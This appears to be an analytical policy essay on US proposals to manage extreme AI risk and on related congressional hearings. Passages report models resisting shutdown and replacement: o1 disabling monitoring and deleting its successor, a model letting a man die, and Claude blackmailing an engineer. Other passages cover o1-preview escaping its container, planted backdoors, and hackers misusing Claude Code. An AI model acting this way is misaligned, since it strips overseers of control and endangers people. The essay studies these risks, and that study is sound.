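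In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent their proposal, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024), to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text and labels it as enacted, but the senators call it a proposal. That November, the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a program to reach artificial general intelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejected that idea the following March and proposed that rival states deter one another from trying to dominate AI. In April 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined how the United States could run such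 a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, without losing its secrets to China.

| Authors and date | Danger they name first | Loss of control | What they ask of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King, April 2024 | Misuse of AI for biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks | Absent | License the most advanced models before release |
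| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November 2024 | None stated; falling behind China is implied | Absent from the recommendation | Fund a race to AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | Rival states seeking dominance | Present, after rival states and terrorists | Deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage; keep dangerous AI from terrorists; make chips at home |
| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | Chinese espionage and sabotage | Present, third of four main challenges | Secure AI companies and data centers; slow China down; prepare for a national project |

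### The senators' four risks

The senators wanted many of the same controls as Gladstone. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, protect the model from theft, and, before releasing it, obtain a license that determined how widely they could share it. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and check who their customers were. Congress could assign oversight to a coordinating body like the committee that reviews foreign investments, to the Commerce or Energy Department, or to a new agency. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in a dangerous field. The senators meant to cover only models that nobody had built yet, whereas Gladstone's illustrative tiers had included GPT-4.

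The license was much narrower than Gladstone's. The evaluation "would only consider" whether a developer had guarded against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A regulator who found that a model resisted being shut down could not have refused it a license for that reason, unless the behavior also made one of those four kinds of attack easier. The only provision for other risks was a duty to study new ones and report them to Congress.

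Romney's own worry may have been broader. He spoke of enormous risks to "national security and our humanity at large", according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. But he said the framework was meant to stop foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing AI, and the release said it would also help American companies keep an advantage over foreign adversaries. Romney said the four senators had worked on the framework for several months, so they probably started before Gladstone published its plan, and the resemblance is weak evidence that they borrowed from it.

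The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noticed the omission. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI told the senators that it was "heartened" by one of the first frameworks in Congress to address extreme risks. It asked them to widen the framework to cover the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems, because these could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

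The narrow list had practical advantages. The government already employs specialists in pathogens, chemical weapons, hacking and nuclear material, and the senators planned to borrow them for the new body. The list was also something that two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent could all sign. The independent, Angus King, co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, according to his office's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). But the framework would have licensed MIRI's well-meaning company, which had a well-guarded model and no malicious customers.

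### The Manhattan Project comparison

Congress created the China commission in October 2000 and requires it to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 commissioners voted for the 2024 report, after six hearings with 59 witnesses. They chose ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important and listed the AGI program first, ahead of a proposal to end the customs exemption for parcels worth less than $800.

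The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch money and broad multiyear contracting authority to hire leading AI, cloud and data center companies for the effort. They also wanted the defense secretary to give the AI industry's supplies the highest defense priority rating, "DX," which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

The commissioners wanted the United States to acquire AGI, which they define as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That definition is closer to what other authors call superintelligence. The text of this recommendation doesn't mention safety, testing or how anyone would keep control of such a system. It doesn't mention China either, although the commission's mandate makes it obvious that China is the rival.

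The comparison with the Manhattan Project conveys urgency, public money and a clear finish line, but it fits poorly in other respects. The bomb's designers could use physics to predict what it would do, whereas, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, AI developers train a model for months and then examine it to find out what it can do. The Manhattan Project also had its own version of the control problem. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that scientists feared the first test might ignite the atmosphere, and that Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable. Compton set the limit at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. The commissioners called for similar speed but did not ask for an equivalent limit on risk.

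An AI project would also be impossible to hide. Harris and Harris say that everyone they asked, from intelligence officials to specialists in energy and AI hardware, agreed that its electricity use would give it away. Intelligence specialists thought spreading the work over several sites wouldn't help, because the communication links between them would be too vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, a large fraction of whom would be Chinese nationals. They do not expect China to wait for the result. They conclude that such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation, and that the worst foreseeable outcome is the death of everyone. Nusca (2025) led his Fortune report on their paper with this case against the project.

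The commission's framing suited Washington at the time. Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, at a moment when neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned to regulate the industry much. Politicians can also agree more easily to give AI companies contracts than to make them apply for licenses. The commissioners had direct access to Congress and made a specific request that appropriators could act on, but the request was for a faster race to AGI, which Gladstone had warned against, without any of the proposed restraints.

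### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that in 2023 published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he wrote a paper with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They argued that governments should view AI "through a national security lens" and listed rival states and terrorists ahead of loss of control among the threats. They called loss of control the least understood of these threats but thought it could permanently undermine national security.

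They worry more about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors, than about people gradually handing decisions to AI or deliberately releasing a dangerous system. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think starting such a process at full speed with today's safeguards would make losing control "highly likely and the default".

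Their answer is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country begins a project to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals have reason to fear that it will lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. The rivals therefore want to stop the project whether or not they trust the country's engineers. They start by spying on it. Then they might bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, they could openly attack the cooling systems or the power supply, then bomb the data center, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that expects all this will see little point in starting. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the major AI powers are already in this position, even without a treaty.

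The model is mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. That balance depended on both sides remaining vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify giant data centers, for instance by burying them deep underground.

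Nuclear retaliation, however, follows a visible attack, while under MAIM a government has to act before its rival finishes, based on an estimate of what the rival is about to build. That is preventive attack, and the precedents in the paper are not encouraging. American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, did not end the Iranian program.

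### Detection, sabotage and escalation

A rival could see a giant data center from space but could not easily tell whether it served ordinary chatbot users or trained a system meant to dominate the world. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough at most of them. They would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, in the spirit of the treaty that let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. They suggest that AI inspectors might eventually examine a project's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing any secrets, though they admit that this is speculative.

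The United States may also know less about Chinese AI research than China knows about American research. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. They want American intelligence agencies to collect much more on Chinese research, including whether Chinese laboratories can control what they build. They also cite reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, made some employees hand in their passports because of the secrets they knew. If a recursion made research ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, an intelligence report three months late would miss the equivalent of two and a half years of ordinary progress.

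The evidence that sabotage could work is stronger. In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured a data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000, and the site's security lead estimated repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The brothers concluded that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion facility for more than six months. Outsiders cannot check this because the brothers blacked out the method, but Hendrycks and colleagues also think data centers are vulnerable, arguing that nobody can currently defend an above-ground one against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and insiders.

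An attack on a data center only delays the company, though, and it might have copies of the model elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues can accept a delay, since they want to postpone superintelligence until the great powers trust each other enough to build it slowly and under joint supervision. The vulnerability may not last, however, which is a harder problem for them. Harris and Harris quote a special forces operator who says that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, and the brothers urge the government and the industry to start hardening data centers at once. If the United States takes their advice, it will remove the weakness that the deterrent depends on, and China could interpret the construction as preparation for a bid for dominance.

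The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Any rival who considers a project an unacceptable risk can attack it, so the most nervous government sets the limit for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that fear of a rival's breakthrough could tempt leaders to strike before their chance disappears. Their remedies come from the Cold War. Governments would agree in advance on a ladder of responses, rising from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks and then bombing, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They would improve their cyberweapons to make bombing less necessary, and put large data centers far from cities. They would also stop smugglers from supplying chips to regimes and groups that threats might not deter.

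These remedies partly conflict. Each side must know that the other is ready to sabotage its projects, yet "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends some cyberattacks because they leave few signs and look like ordinary training faults. A developer whose model turned out badly could blame a foreign government for its own mistakes. Harris and Harris, who had corresponded with Hendrycks about MAIM, called the resulting balance "potentially unstable". They also warned that if American agents planted hidden instructions in a Chinese model, they might trigger the dangerous behavior that everyone wanted to prevent. A former Mossad cyber operative described the reverse case to them, in which the United States builds a superweapon and finds that China or Russia has planted a backdoor in it.

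Hendrycks departed from Washington's usual approach to China on chip controls. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation, for its article *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, that completely cutting China off from advanced chips might eventually encourage it to invade Taiwan, where most of them are made. He wanted to use the controls mainly against terrorists and smaller hostile states, and thought China might even cooperate.

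The security framing gave his warning a better hearing. Hendrycks said that national security officials easily understood that a system able to cure diseases could also create them, and had become "more receptive to contemplating these sorts of risks". The paper also distances its authors from "doomers" and places its recommendations midway between accelerating without restrictions and pausing AI altogether. But Hendrycks's example concerned weaponization rather than loss of control, and the paper's domestic remedies have the same slant. The compulsory government tests it proposes would measure whether a model could help someone build or use a weapon. Its main answer to the intelligence recursion is the threat of foreign sabotage. It describes ways to contain and monitor AI researchers, but only as measures that a project "could consider". The authors prefer legal liability for developers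 to licenses, arguing that good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

### Racing and caution

Racing makes loss of control more likely because safeguards take time and computing power. Chips that researchers use to test control methods can't speed up development, and if people reviewed everything that AI systems did as researchers, the work would slow to human speed. A government that feared defeat would be tempted to cut back on safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. The overall risk grows when several countries make that choice. If three countries each ran an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27 percent.

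The opposite argument is that only a country with a secure lead can take the time to be careful. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the Harris brothers discussed the choice as a dilemma for American policymakers, and Mark Beall later described it to Congress as "two races". The brothers favor seeking a lead. They argue that the further ahead the United States is, the longer it has to develop tools for controlling a superintelligence before a rival forces it to act. But they say that if the country came very close to superintelligence before it had those tools, pushing on "could create more problems than it solves". Until then, they would have a national project build the narrowest tools that give the United States a lasting advantage.

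The argument depends on how long control research takes, which nobody knows. If it takes three years and the United States is one year ahead, a three-year pause would leave the country two years behind a rival that kept going. Officials would face the original choice again after the first year, when the lead ran out.

Harris and Harris write that until the AI companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". Security professionals described to them how an American company might come close to superintelligence while Chinese agents stole what they needed, sabotaged the company's remaining work and gave the technology to Chinese firms to finish. In that case, faster American research would help China. The brothers conclude that the United States must protect its own laboratories and also delay China's progress "by any means necessary", because nobody knows how hard control will be. Both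 2025 strategies therefore include sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to prevent anyone from pulling ahead, while Harris and Harris want it to keep the United States ahead, but China would have no way of knowing which purpose was behind a particular attack.

Harris and Harris had better evidence about loss of control than Gladstone had offered in 2024, when the firm relied heavily on theory. They describe a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to retrieve text from a software container, an isolated space for running programs. A bug kept the container from starting, so the model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to launch a new container that printed the text. Nobody had told it to do this, although it was still pursuing its assigned task. In tests by Apollo Research, a later model, o1, tried to disable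 a monitoring system in 2 percent of cases when the testers led it to believe that it would be shut down, and tried to delete its successor in 13 percent of cases when it found memos about its own replacement. These were staged situations, so they show that a model can act this way but not how often one would in ordinary use.

The brothers also asked 12 current and former researchers at leading AI companies about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Their answers typically ranged from 10 to 80 percent and were seldom lower. Those with a financial interest in the companies gave much the same answers as those without. That counts against the suspicion that people exaggerate the danger so that regulation will favor their employers, but 12 people who agreed to talk to Gladstone are a small and probably worried sample. The brothers were optimistic that a national project could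 control its systems well enough for its purposes.

The report's executive summary presents the danger in military terms. It says a national project would have to develop "denial capabilities", AI tools for holding back rivals, and warns that such a capability "is useless if it behaves unpredictably". The summary mentions the possibility that nobody can control a superintelligence at all only in a footnote, and its published text doesn't contain the word "extinction", which had made headlines for the firm a year earlier. This wording has an obvious appeal, since an officer who finds talk of extinction absurd will still want a weapon that obeys orders. It also treats loss of control as a defect for engineers to correct before deployment, which is a much weaker reason for not building the system.

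Later in the report, the brothers propose stronger safeguards than the other three documents. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve major decisions, such as starting a dangerous training run. A full-time technical official would assess the risk of losing control and report directly to the head of the project, and researchers who disagreed with their managers would have legal protection. The project would also have to be able to halt development if the evidence suggested that control was too difficult. Harris and Harris still expected resistance. Many insiders doubted that their own bosses would act on signs that a model was deceiving people, and one former researcher said that if his old company got there first, "we're fucked". These safeguards would bind only people working in a national project, while the 2024 plan would have bound every large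 developer.

Harris and Harris also consider the hardest case, in which China is close behind in the final stage of the race and the Americans don't trust their own control methods. They describe one of the best things the United States could have in that situation, but they blacked out the description, so readers without the full text can't judge whether it would let the country slow down or help it go faster.

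## What former officials told Congress, June 2025 to June 2026

On June 25, 2025, two months after Gladstone AI published its second report, the firm's former chief executive, Mark Beall, brought the warning to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He testified alongside Jack Clark of Anthropic and Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute. The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by describing a new Cold War with AI at its center, and cited Beall's work at the Joint AI Center and Gladstone when introducing him.

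### Two races with China

Beall argued that the United States was in two races with China. The first is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, with AI as the latest tool. Beall called it the old game of great power politics "played with new pieces". The second is toward superintelligence, and he described it as "humanity against time". He said Nobel laureates in physics and winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, were warning that people might lose control of very advanced systems.

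In the first race, when a Chinese company makes a sale that an American company wanted, one country gains roughly what the other loses. In the second, if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first suffers along with everyone else, so both governments have a reason to hold back. Beall therefore wanted to compete hard in the first race and get ready for the second. He grouped his proposals under "protect", "promote" and "prepare".

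Under "protect", he wanted to stop the Chinese military from buying, stealing or downloading American technology. He cited an estimate by two research institutes that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in 2024. Under "promote", he asked for deregulation, faster construction, exports to allies and quicker adoption by soldiers and intelligence officers. He thought AI could help make the American military "twice as lethal at half the cost".

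The loss-of-control proposals came under "prepare". Beall urged Congress to establish a classified test and evaluation program "for measuring loss of control risk and weaponization risk". The government would measure what advanced systems can do and how they behave, and legislators would use the results to decide what to do next. This was more modest than the licensing agency he and the Harris brothers had proposed in 2024, because a testing program does not by itself restrict companies.

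Beall did not say why the program should be classified. Clark's written testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party contains one good reason, that developers can tailor their models to tests they have seen. But secrecy would also keep voters from learning that a model had failed. Clark wanted federal testing too, but through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that runs unclassified evaluations. He wanted it to test models for behavior such as blackmail as well as for help with weapons. Because two of the three witnesses made overlapping requests on the same morning, a later testing bill's resemblance to Beall's testimony is not enough to show that the bill came from it.

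Beall's last proposal was a narrow dialogue with China, to begin if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. He told the members that he was not suggesting a "Facebook friend request" and that the United States would keep competing. He said the two governments might discuss limits on superintelligence if they could find ways to verify each other's conduct. Verification matters because a government that expected to control its own system would be tempted to cheat.

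The main weakness in Beall's argument is that he did not explain how the country could speed up in one race and hold back in the other when the same companies, chips and researchers serve both. Deregulation and more data centers would help American firms beat Chinese ones, but would also bring superintelligence closer. Export controls fit both halves of his argument better, because they slow China's commercial progress and may leave more time for research on control, if the United States uses it.

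### One warning for three audiences

Beall had already used "protect, promote, and prepare" in a talk that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, posted on May 31, less than a month before the hearing. In the talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), he asked the audience to imagine a system with devastating weapons that pursued goals nobody had given it and resisted shutdown. Once such a system had escaped, he said, "no army can defeat it, no firewall can contain it". According to the published summary, he was prepared to consider drastic measures, including nationalization if necessary, and saw a window of perhaps three years in which to act.

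Beall's (2025) written statement for the hearing was milder than the talk but still stark. It uses the word "existential" three times, describes "humanity against time and our own creation", compares the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, and concludes that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". It also suggests that the two countries may need a treaty.

Beall softened the language again when he spoke. The "existential challenge" of the written statement became a "strategic challenge", and the "existential crisis" became simply a crisis. He left out the treaty and the line about survival, and told members that his proposals would help assure "American dominance" and "American victory". But he was more precise in two respects, using the phrase "loss of control" and asking for the classified testing program, neither of which he had done in the written statement.

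Speakers often trim their prepared text, and Beall may have wanted to sound less alarming to a committee concerned with China. Members who listened but did not read his written statement heard that superintelligence was dangerous, but not that the race to build it was unwinnable. Nearly two-fifths of his spoken opening statement, by line count, still dealt with superintelligence and how to prepare for it.

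### What members asked him

Fourteen members asked questions. Eight of them put at least one to Beall or to a panel that included him, and he answered seven.

| Member | Subject | How the question reached Beall | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar | Chip smuggling | Directly | Gaps in export controls are glaring; tracking chips after sale is essential |
| LaHood | State AI laws | Directly, after Mahnken | Ideally, federal guardrails that override state laws |
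| Moulton | International norms for AI | Directly, after Mahnken | Agree on aims for nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and superintelligence |
| Johnson | Data centers abroad | Directly | Acceptable for now if American companies control them |
| Hinson | Espionage and leaks of models | Directly | Restrict cloud access to chips; decide when publishing a model is too dangerous |
| Tokuda | Loss of control by China, Russia or any other state | To the whole panel, for written reply | None in the transcript |
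| Moran | AI that does AI research; the "red line" for China | Directly, after Clark | The danger starts when a system can build its own successors |
| Khanna | Jobs | To anyone on the panel, after Clark | People may become unemployable |

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also asked all the witnesses for ways to get more electricity onto the grid, but only Clark replied.

Three questions were about keeping chips, computing power and models out of the wrong hands, one was about state laws, one was about international norms and one was about jobs. Only Moran and Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Beall about systems that people might be unable to control, and both spoke in the last fifth of the hearing.

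Beall could have steered other questions toward loss of control, but did so only once. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how governments could agree on limits for the most dangerous uses of AI. Beall began with inventions that could upset the nuclear balance, such as new missile defenses, then discussed autonomous weapons, for which the Pentagon has had rules since 2012. He finished with superintelligence, saying that such systems might be to people as people are to snails, and by then Moulton had run out of time.

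When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether Congress should block state AI laws, Beall compared AI to nuclear power. He said that lax oversight had probably led to a nuclear accident, and that the excessive regulation that followed had cost the country access to nuclear energy. He suggested that sensible federal rules now might prevent a similar overreaction to AI. Clark made a similar prediction. In this argument, an accident is bad mainly because Congress will regulate too much afterward. That is a good argument to make to a Republican who fears regulation, but it does not apply to an accident that nobody can reverse.

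Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked about spying and leaks. Beall first thanked her for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", because he wanted language that conveyed the stakes. He recommended closing a loophole that let Chinese customers use restricted chips through cloud services. He said it was harder to decide when a model had become too dangerous to publish, since a Chinese developer could download its weights and run them on chips it already owned.

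The members also changed the warning as they repeated it. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Beall that he had said losing "this race" could trigger a global crisis, and concluded, "We have got to win." Beall had said that a crisis might follow if any nation developed superintelligence, "particularly" a hostile one. In Johnson's version, the danger was losing the race. Beall did not correct him and answered the question about foreign data centers.

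Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He said the first nation to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. This contradicted Beall's written statement, but Torres questioned Clark instead. Clark accepted only part of the comparison to the Manhattan Project. He said that private companies had built the leading AI systems, but that the United States should keep the necessary energy and computing power at home, as it had with the bomb.

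Moran came closest to Beall's concern when he observed that AI systems would soon carry out their own research, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how the United States could use this while keeping the Chinese from doing the same, and what red line China must not cross. Beall replied that developers grow AI systems instead of building them, and that the work is closer to alchemy than to science. He said the clear red line was a system able to "take control of its own destiny" and build its successors, at which point the government would have to get involved in testing.

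Beall's red line applies to any country, and the available evidence suggested that an American company would reach it first. According to Clark's written testimony, the latest version of DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model, achieved a median speedup of 8.5 percent in training another AI model, compared with 200 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 400 percent for an experienced human engineer. The figures cover only one task, and Anthropic, which ran the test, had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, a member who took Beall's red line seriously would have had reason to ask Clark about Anthropic. Moran instead agreed that the line was critical and repeated that the country had to win the race.

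Tokuda asked the most direct question about loss of control. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, whether that would endanger other countries, and whether a failure by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She had earlier called superintelligence an existential threat, citing Beall's testimony, which suggests that she or her staff had read the written version. Her five minutes were over, so she asked the panel to reply for the record. The transcript has a place for the replies, but it doesn't contain any.

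### The blackmail experiments

The members who wanted to discuss a model's refusal to obey turned to Clark, probably because his company, Anthropic, had run the experiments. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, described a test in which an AI named Alex learned that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it, and had a chance to let him die. Krishnamoorthi asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself. Clark explained that Anthropic puts its models in extreme situations to study them and, when pressed, agreed that Alex had.

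Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried about the test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, "and if not, why not?" Clark said no, because American companies publish this kind of research and increasingly do it with the government. He said the severe risk lay in Chinese models, where outsiders would not know about such behavior. Dunn then asked about models that behave well for months and later change. He was not sure he felt "a lot better" after Clark said that developers can plant such a hidden response and that one of his teams would need about a month to check a single model for it.

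Clark's reassurance was weak. Publishing a problem doesn't solve it, and his own example of a month-long search shows how hard the problem is to find. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Clark had been helpful but "constantly pulled back from the brink", and accused Anthropic of strategically hiding how bad it knew things to be. Clark's answer to Dunn fits the complaint about tone, but the hearing doesn't establish whether the charge about motive is true.

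Mowshowitz also quoted a summary by Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who interpreted Beall's second race as the risk that any nation developing superintelligence could lose control of it. People who already followed the subject evidently understood Beall, but Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* does not mention superintelligence. It quotes him only on the overregulation of nuclear power and the need for smart guardrails.

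### The case against caution

Mahnken opposed slowing down more clearly than any other witness. In his written testimony, Mahnken (2025) wrote that the United States could fail in two ways. It could "take counsel of our fears" and lose momentum until China overtook it, or it could carelessly let China take its innovations and data. When Johnson asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, Mahnken answered "Absolutely" twice. He was more worried that Americans would tie themselves in knots over everything that might happen. He suspected, without offering evidence, that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

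Asked which mistakes Congress might make on AI, Mahnken mentioned letting the free market rule before he mentioned overregulation. He considered export controls, the subject of his first job in defense, extremely important but insufficient. He said they had worked well for nuclear weapons because a small group of people held a well-defined set of materials and know-how. They may be less effective for AI, where companies publish models and employ thousands of people.

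Mahnken's disagreement with Beall was less direct than it appears, because Mahnken assumed that the leading country would be able to use what it had built, while Beall's second race was about a system that nobody could use safely. Mahnken did not discuss superintelligence, and no member asked whether his advice would still hold if the leading country could not control its own system.

Mahnken did describe a danger from trusting AI too much. Chinese officers treat war as a science with correct answers, he said, and might let algorithms make decisions for them. They could persuade themselves that AI had found the perfect plan and start a war they could not win. That is close to passive loss of control, but Mahnken attributed the risk to Chinese military culture and believed that Americans would keep people at the center of decisions. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican and former counterintelligence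 officer, replied that the United States also had to be realistic about what to expect from AI.

Clark rejected the idea that safety and speed were in conflict. He told Johnson that car buyers value airbags and seat belts, and that safer American AI would sell better around the world. The analogy fits loss of control less well than it fits faults that customers notice and pay to avoid, because loss of control could hurt people who never bought the product. Clark seemed less certain later in the hearing, when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside experts should have to verify some high-risk AI. Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of weighing safety against moving as fast as possible. He thought it was too early to decide on mandatory tests and hoped that standard tests would exist within a year.

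### "Engineering our own destruction"

Beall returned to Congress on April 16, 2026, for a roundtable with two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee. *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, 2026), published a week earlier, listed the topics as economic growth, national defense and shortages of chips, skilled workers and energy. The chairmen hoped to learn how Congress could "promote American dominance" and relieve the strains on the industry. The announcement did not mention loss of control.

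This event was a roundtable, which Burlison, a Missouri Republican, called an informal discussion, and members could interrupt at any time. Beall sat with six other guests, including the president of a technology think tank, a lobbyist for manufacturers, John Deere's chief technology officer and the founder of a company that automates factories. The House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026) records Burlison's prepared remarks, which introduced Beall as the Pentagon's first AI policy director and the co-author of a "seminal report" for the State Department, published two years earlier. The text misprints Beall's first name as "Bark" and gets his employer's name wrong.

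AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns.

Crane addressed the whole panel. The reporter then summarized how the guests had responded to lawmakers in general, and paraphrased Beall in the next paragraph without saying which question he was answering. The nearest thing to a reply came from Robert Atkinson, the think tank president, who said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," according to the text that the Office of Rep. Dave Min (2026) reposted under the same title. Atkinson added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know much more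 about how the models work.

The only remark the article attributes to Beall is about competitiveness, although he had told the same chamber ten months earlier that the country needed to measure the risk of losing control. He may have given Crane a reply that the article left out, so it would be unfair to claim that he answered a question about human extinction by talking about competition.

Many members were already worried about Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the company had restricted to selected customers because of its ability to break into computer systems. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared a loss of control in which an AI system stopped American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on Burlison's subcommittee, doubted that Congress would put sensible rules in place before "the house is on fire".

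### Other former officials and export controls

Three other witnesses with government or security backgrounds testified about AI between December 2025 and June 2026. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy for President Biden's National Security Council. David Feith served in the State Department during Trump's first term and later on the National Security Council staff. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, spoke for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute that takes a hard line on China. In their statements, Chhabra and Feith identified themselves only by their current positions, Chhabra as Anthropic's head of national security and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, and Feith as a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute.

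All three concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China.

| Statement | Loss of control | Chips and export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Beall, June 2025 (spoken) | A main theme, with a request for testing | A few lines on smuggling |
| Clark, June 2025 (written) | A short section on "accident risks" | First of three recommendations |
| Mahnken, June 2025 (written) | Absent | Absent, apart from protecting data |
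| Chhabra, December 2025 | Two brief references, both about Chinese models | Three of four recommendations |
| FDD, January 2026 | Absent | Nearly the whole statement |
| Feith, June 2026 | Absent from the main text | Nearly the whole statement |

Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that the main point to remember from his 13-page statement was that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor members could control. His first three recommendations were tighter controls on chips, on the machines that make them, and on remote access to computing power and American models. The fourth was a set of voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, to be agreed with allies. In that recommendation, he listed "misaligned behavior" among the risks from Chinese models, after data security, privacy, censorship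 and political bias. He added that leading Chinese laboratories, unlike most major American ones, do not usually publish details of their tests for misalignment.

Chhabra, who like Clark worked for Anthropic, did not mention the blackmail experiment that Clark had described to the House six months earlier. His main example of danger was a case of weaponization. Anthropic had found in September 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated its Claude Code tool into attacking about 30 organizations. The AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for strategic decisions. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that this was the first documented espionage campaign of its kind.

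The House Foreign Affairs Committee held its January 2026 hearing after the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip, though not Nvidia's most advanced. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) compares the decision to selling Beijing the propulsion systems of American nuclear submarines. The statement argues against three claims: that China's chip industry is almost level with America's, that Chinese companies will become dependent on American chips, and that the United States has already lost. It asks Congress to reverse the policy and to press Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling China chipmaking equipment and services. The dangers it lists include Chinese nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare, autonomous drones and biological warfare, but not an AI system escaping the control of its Chinese or American developers.

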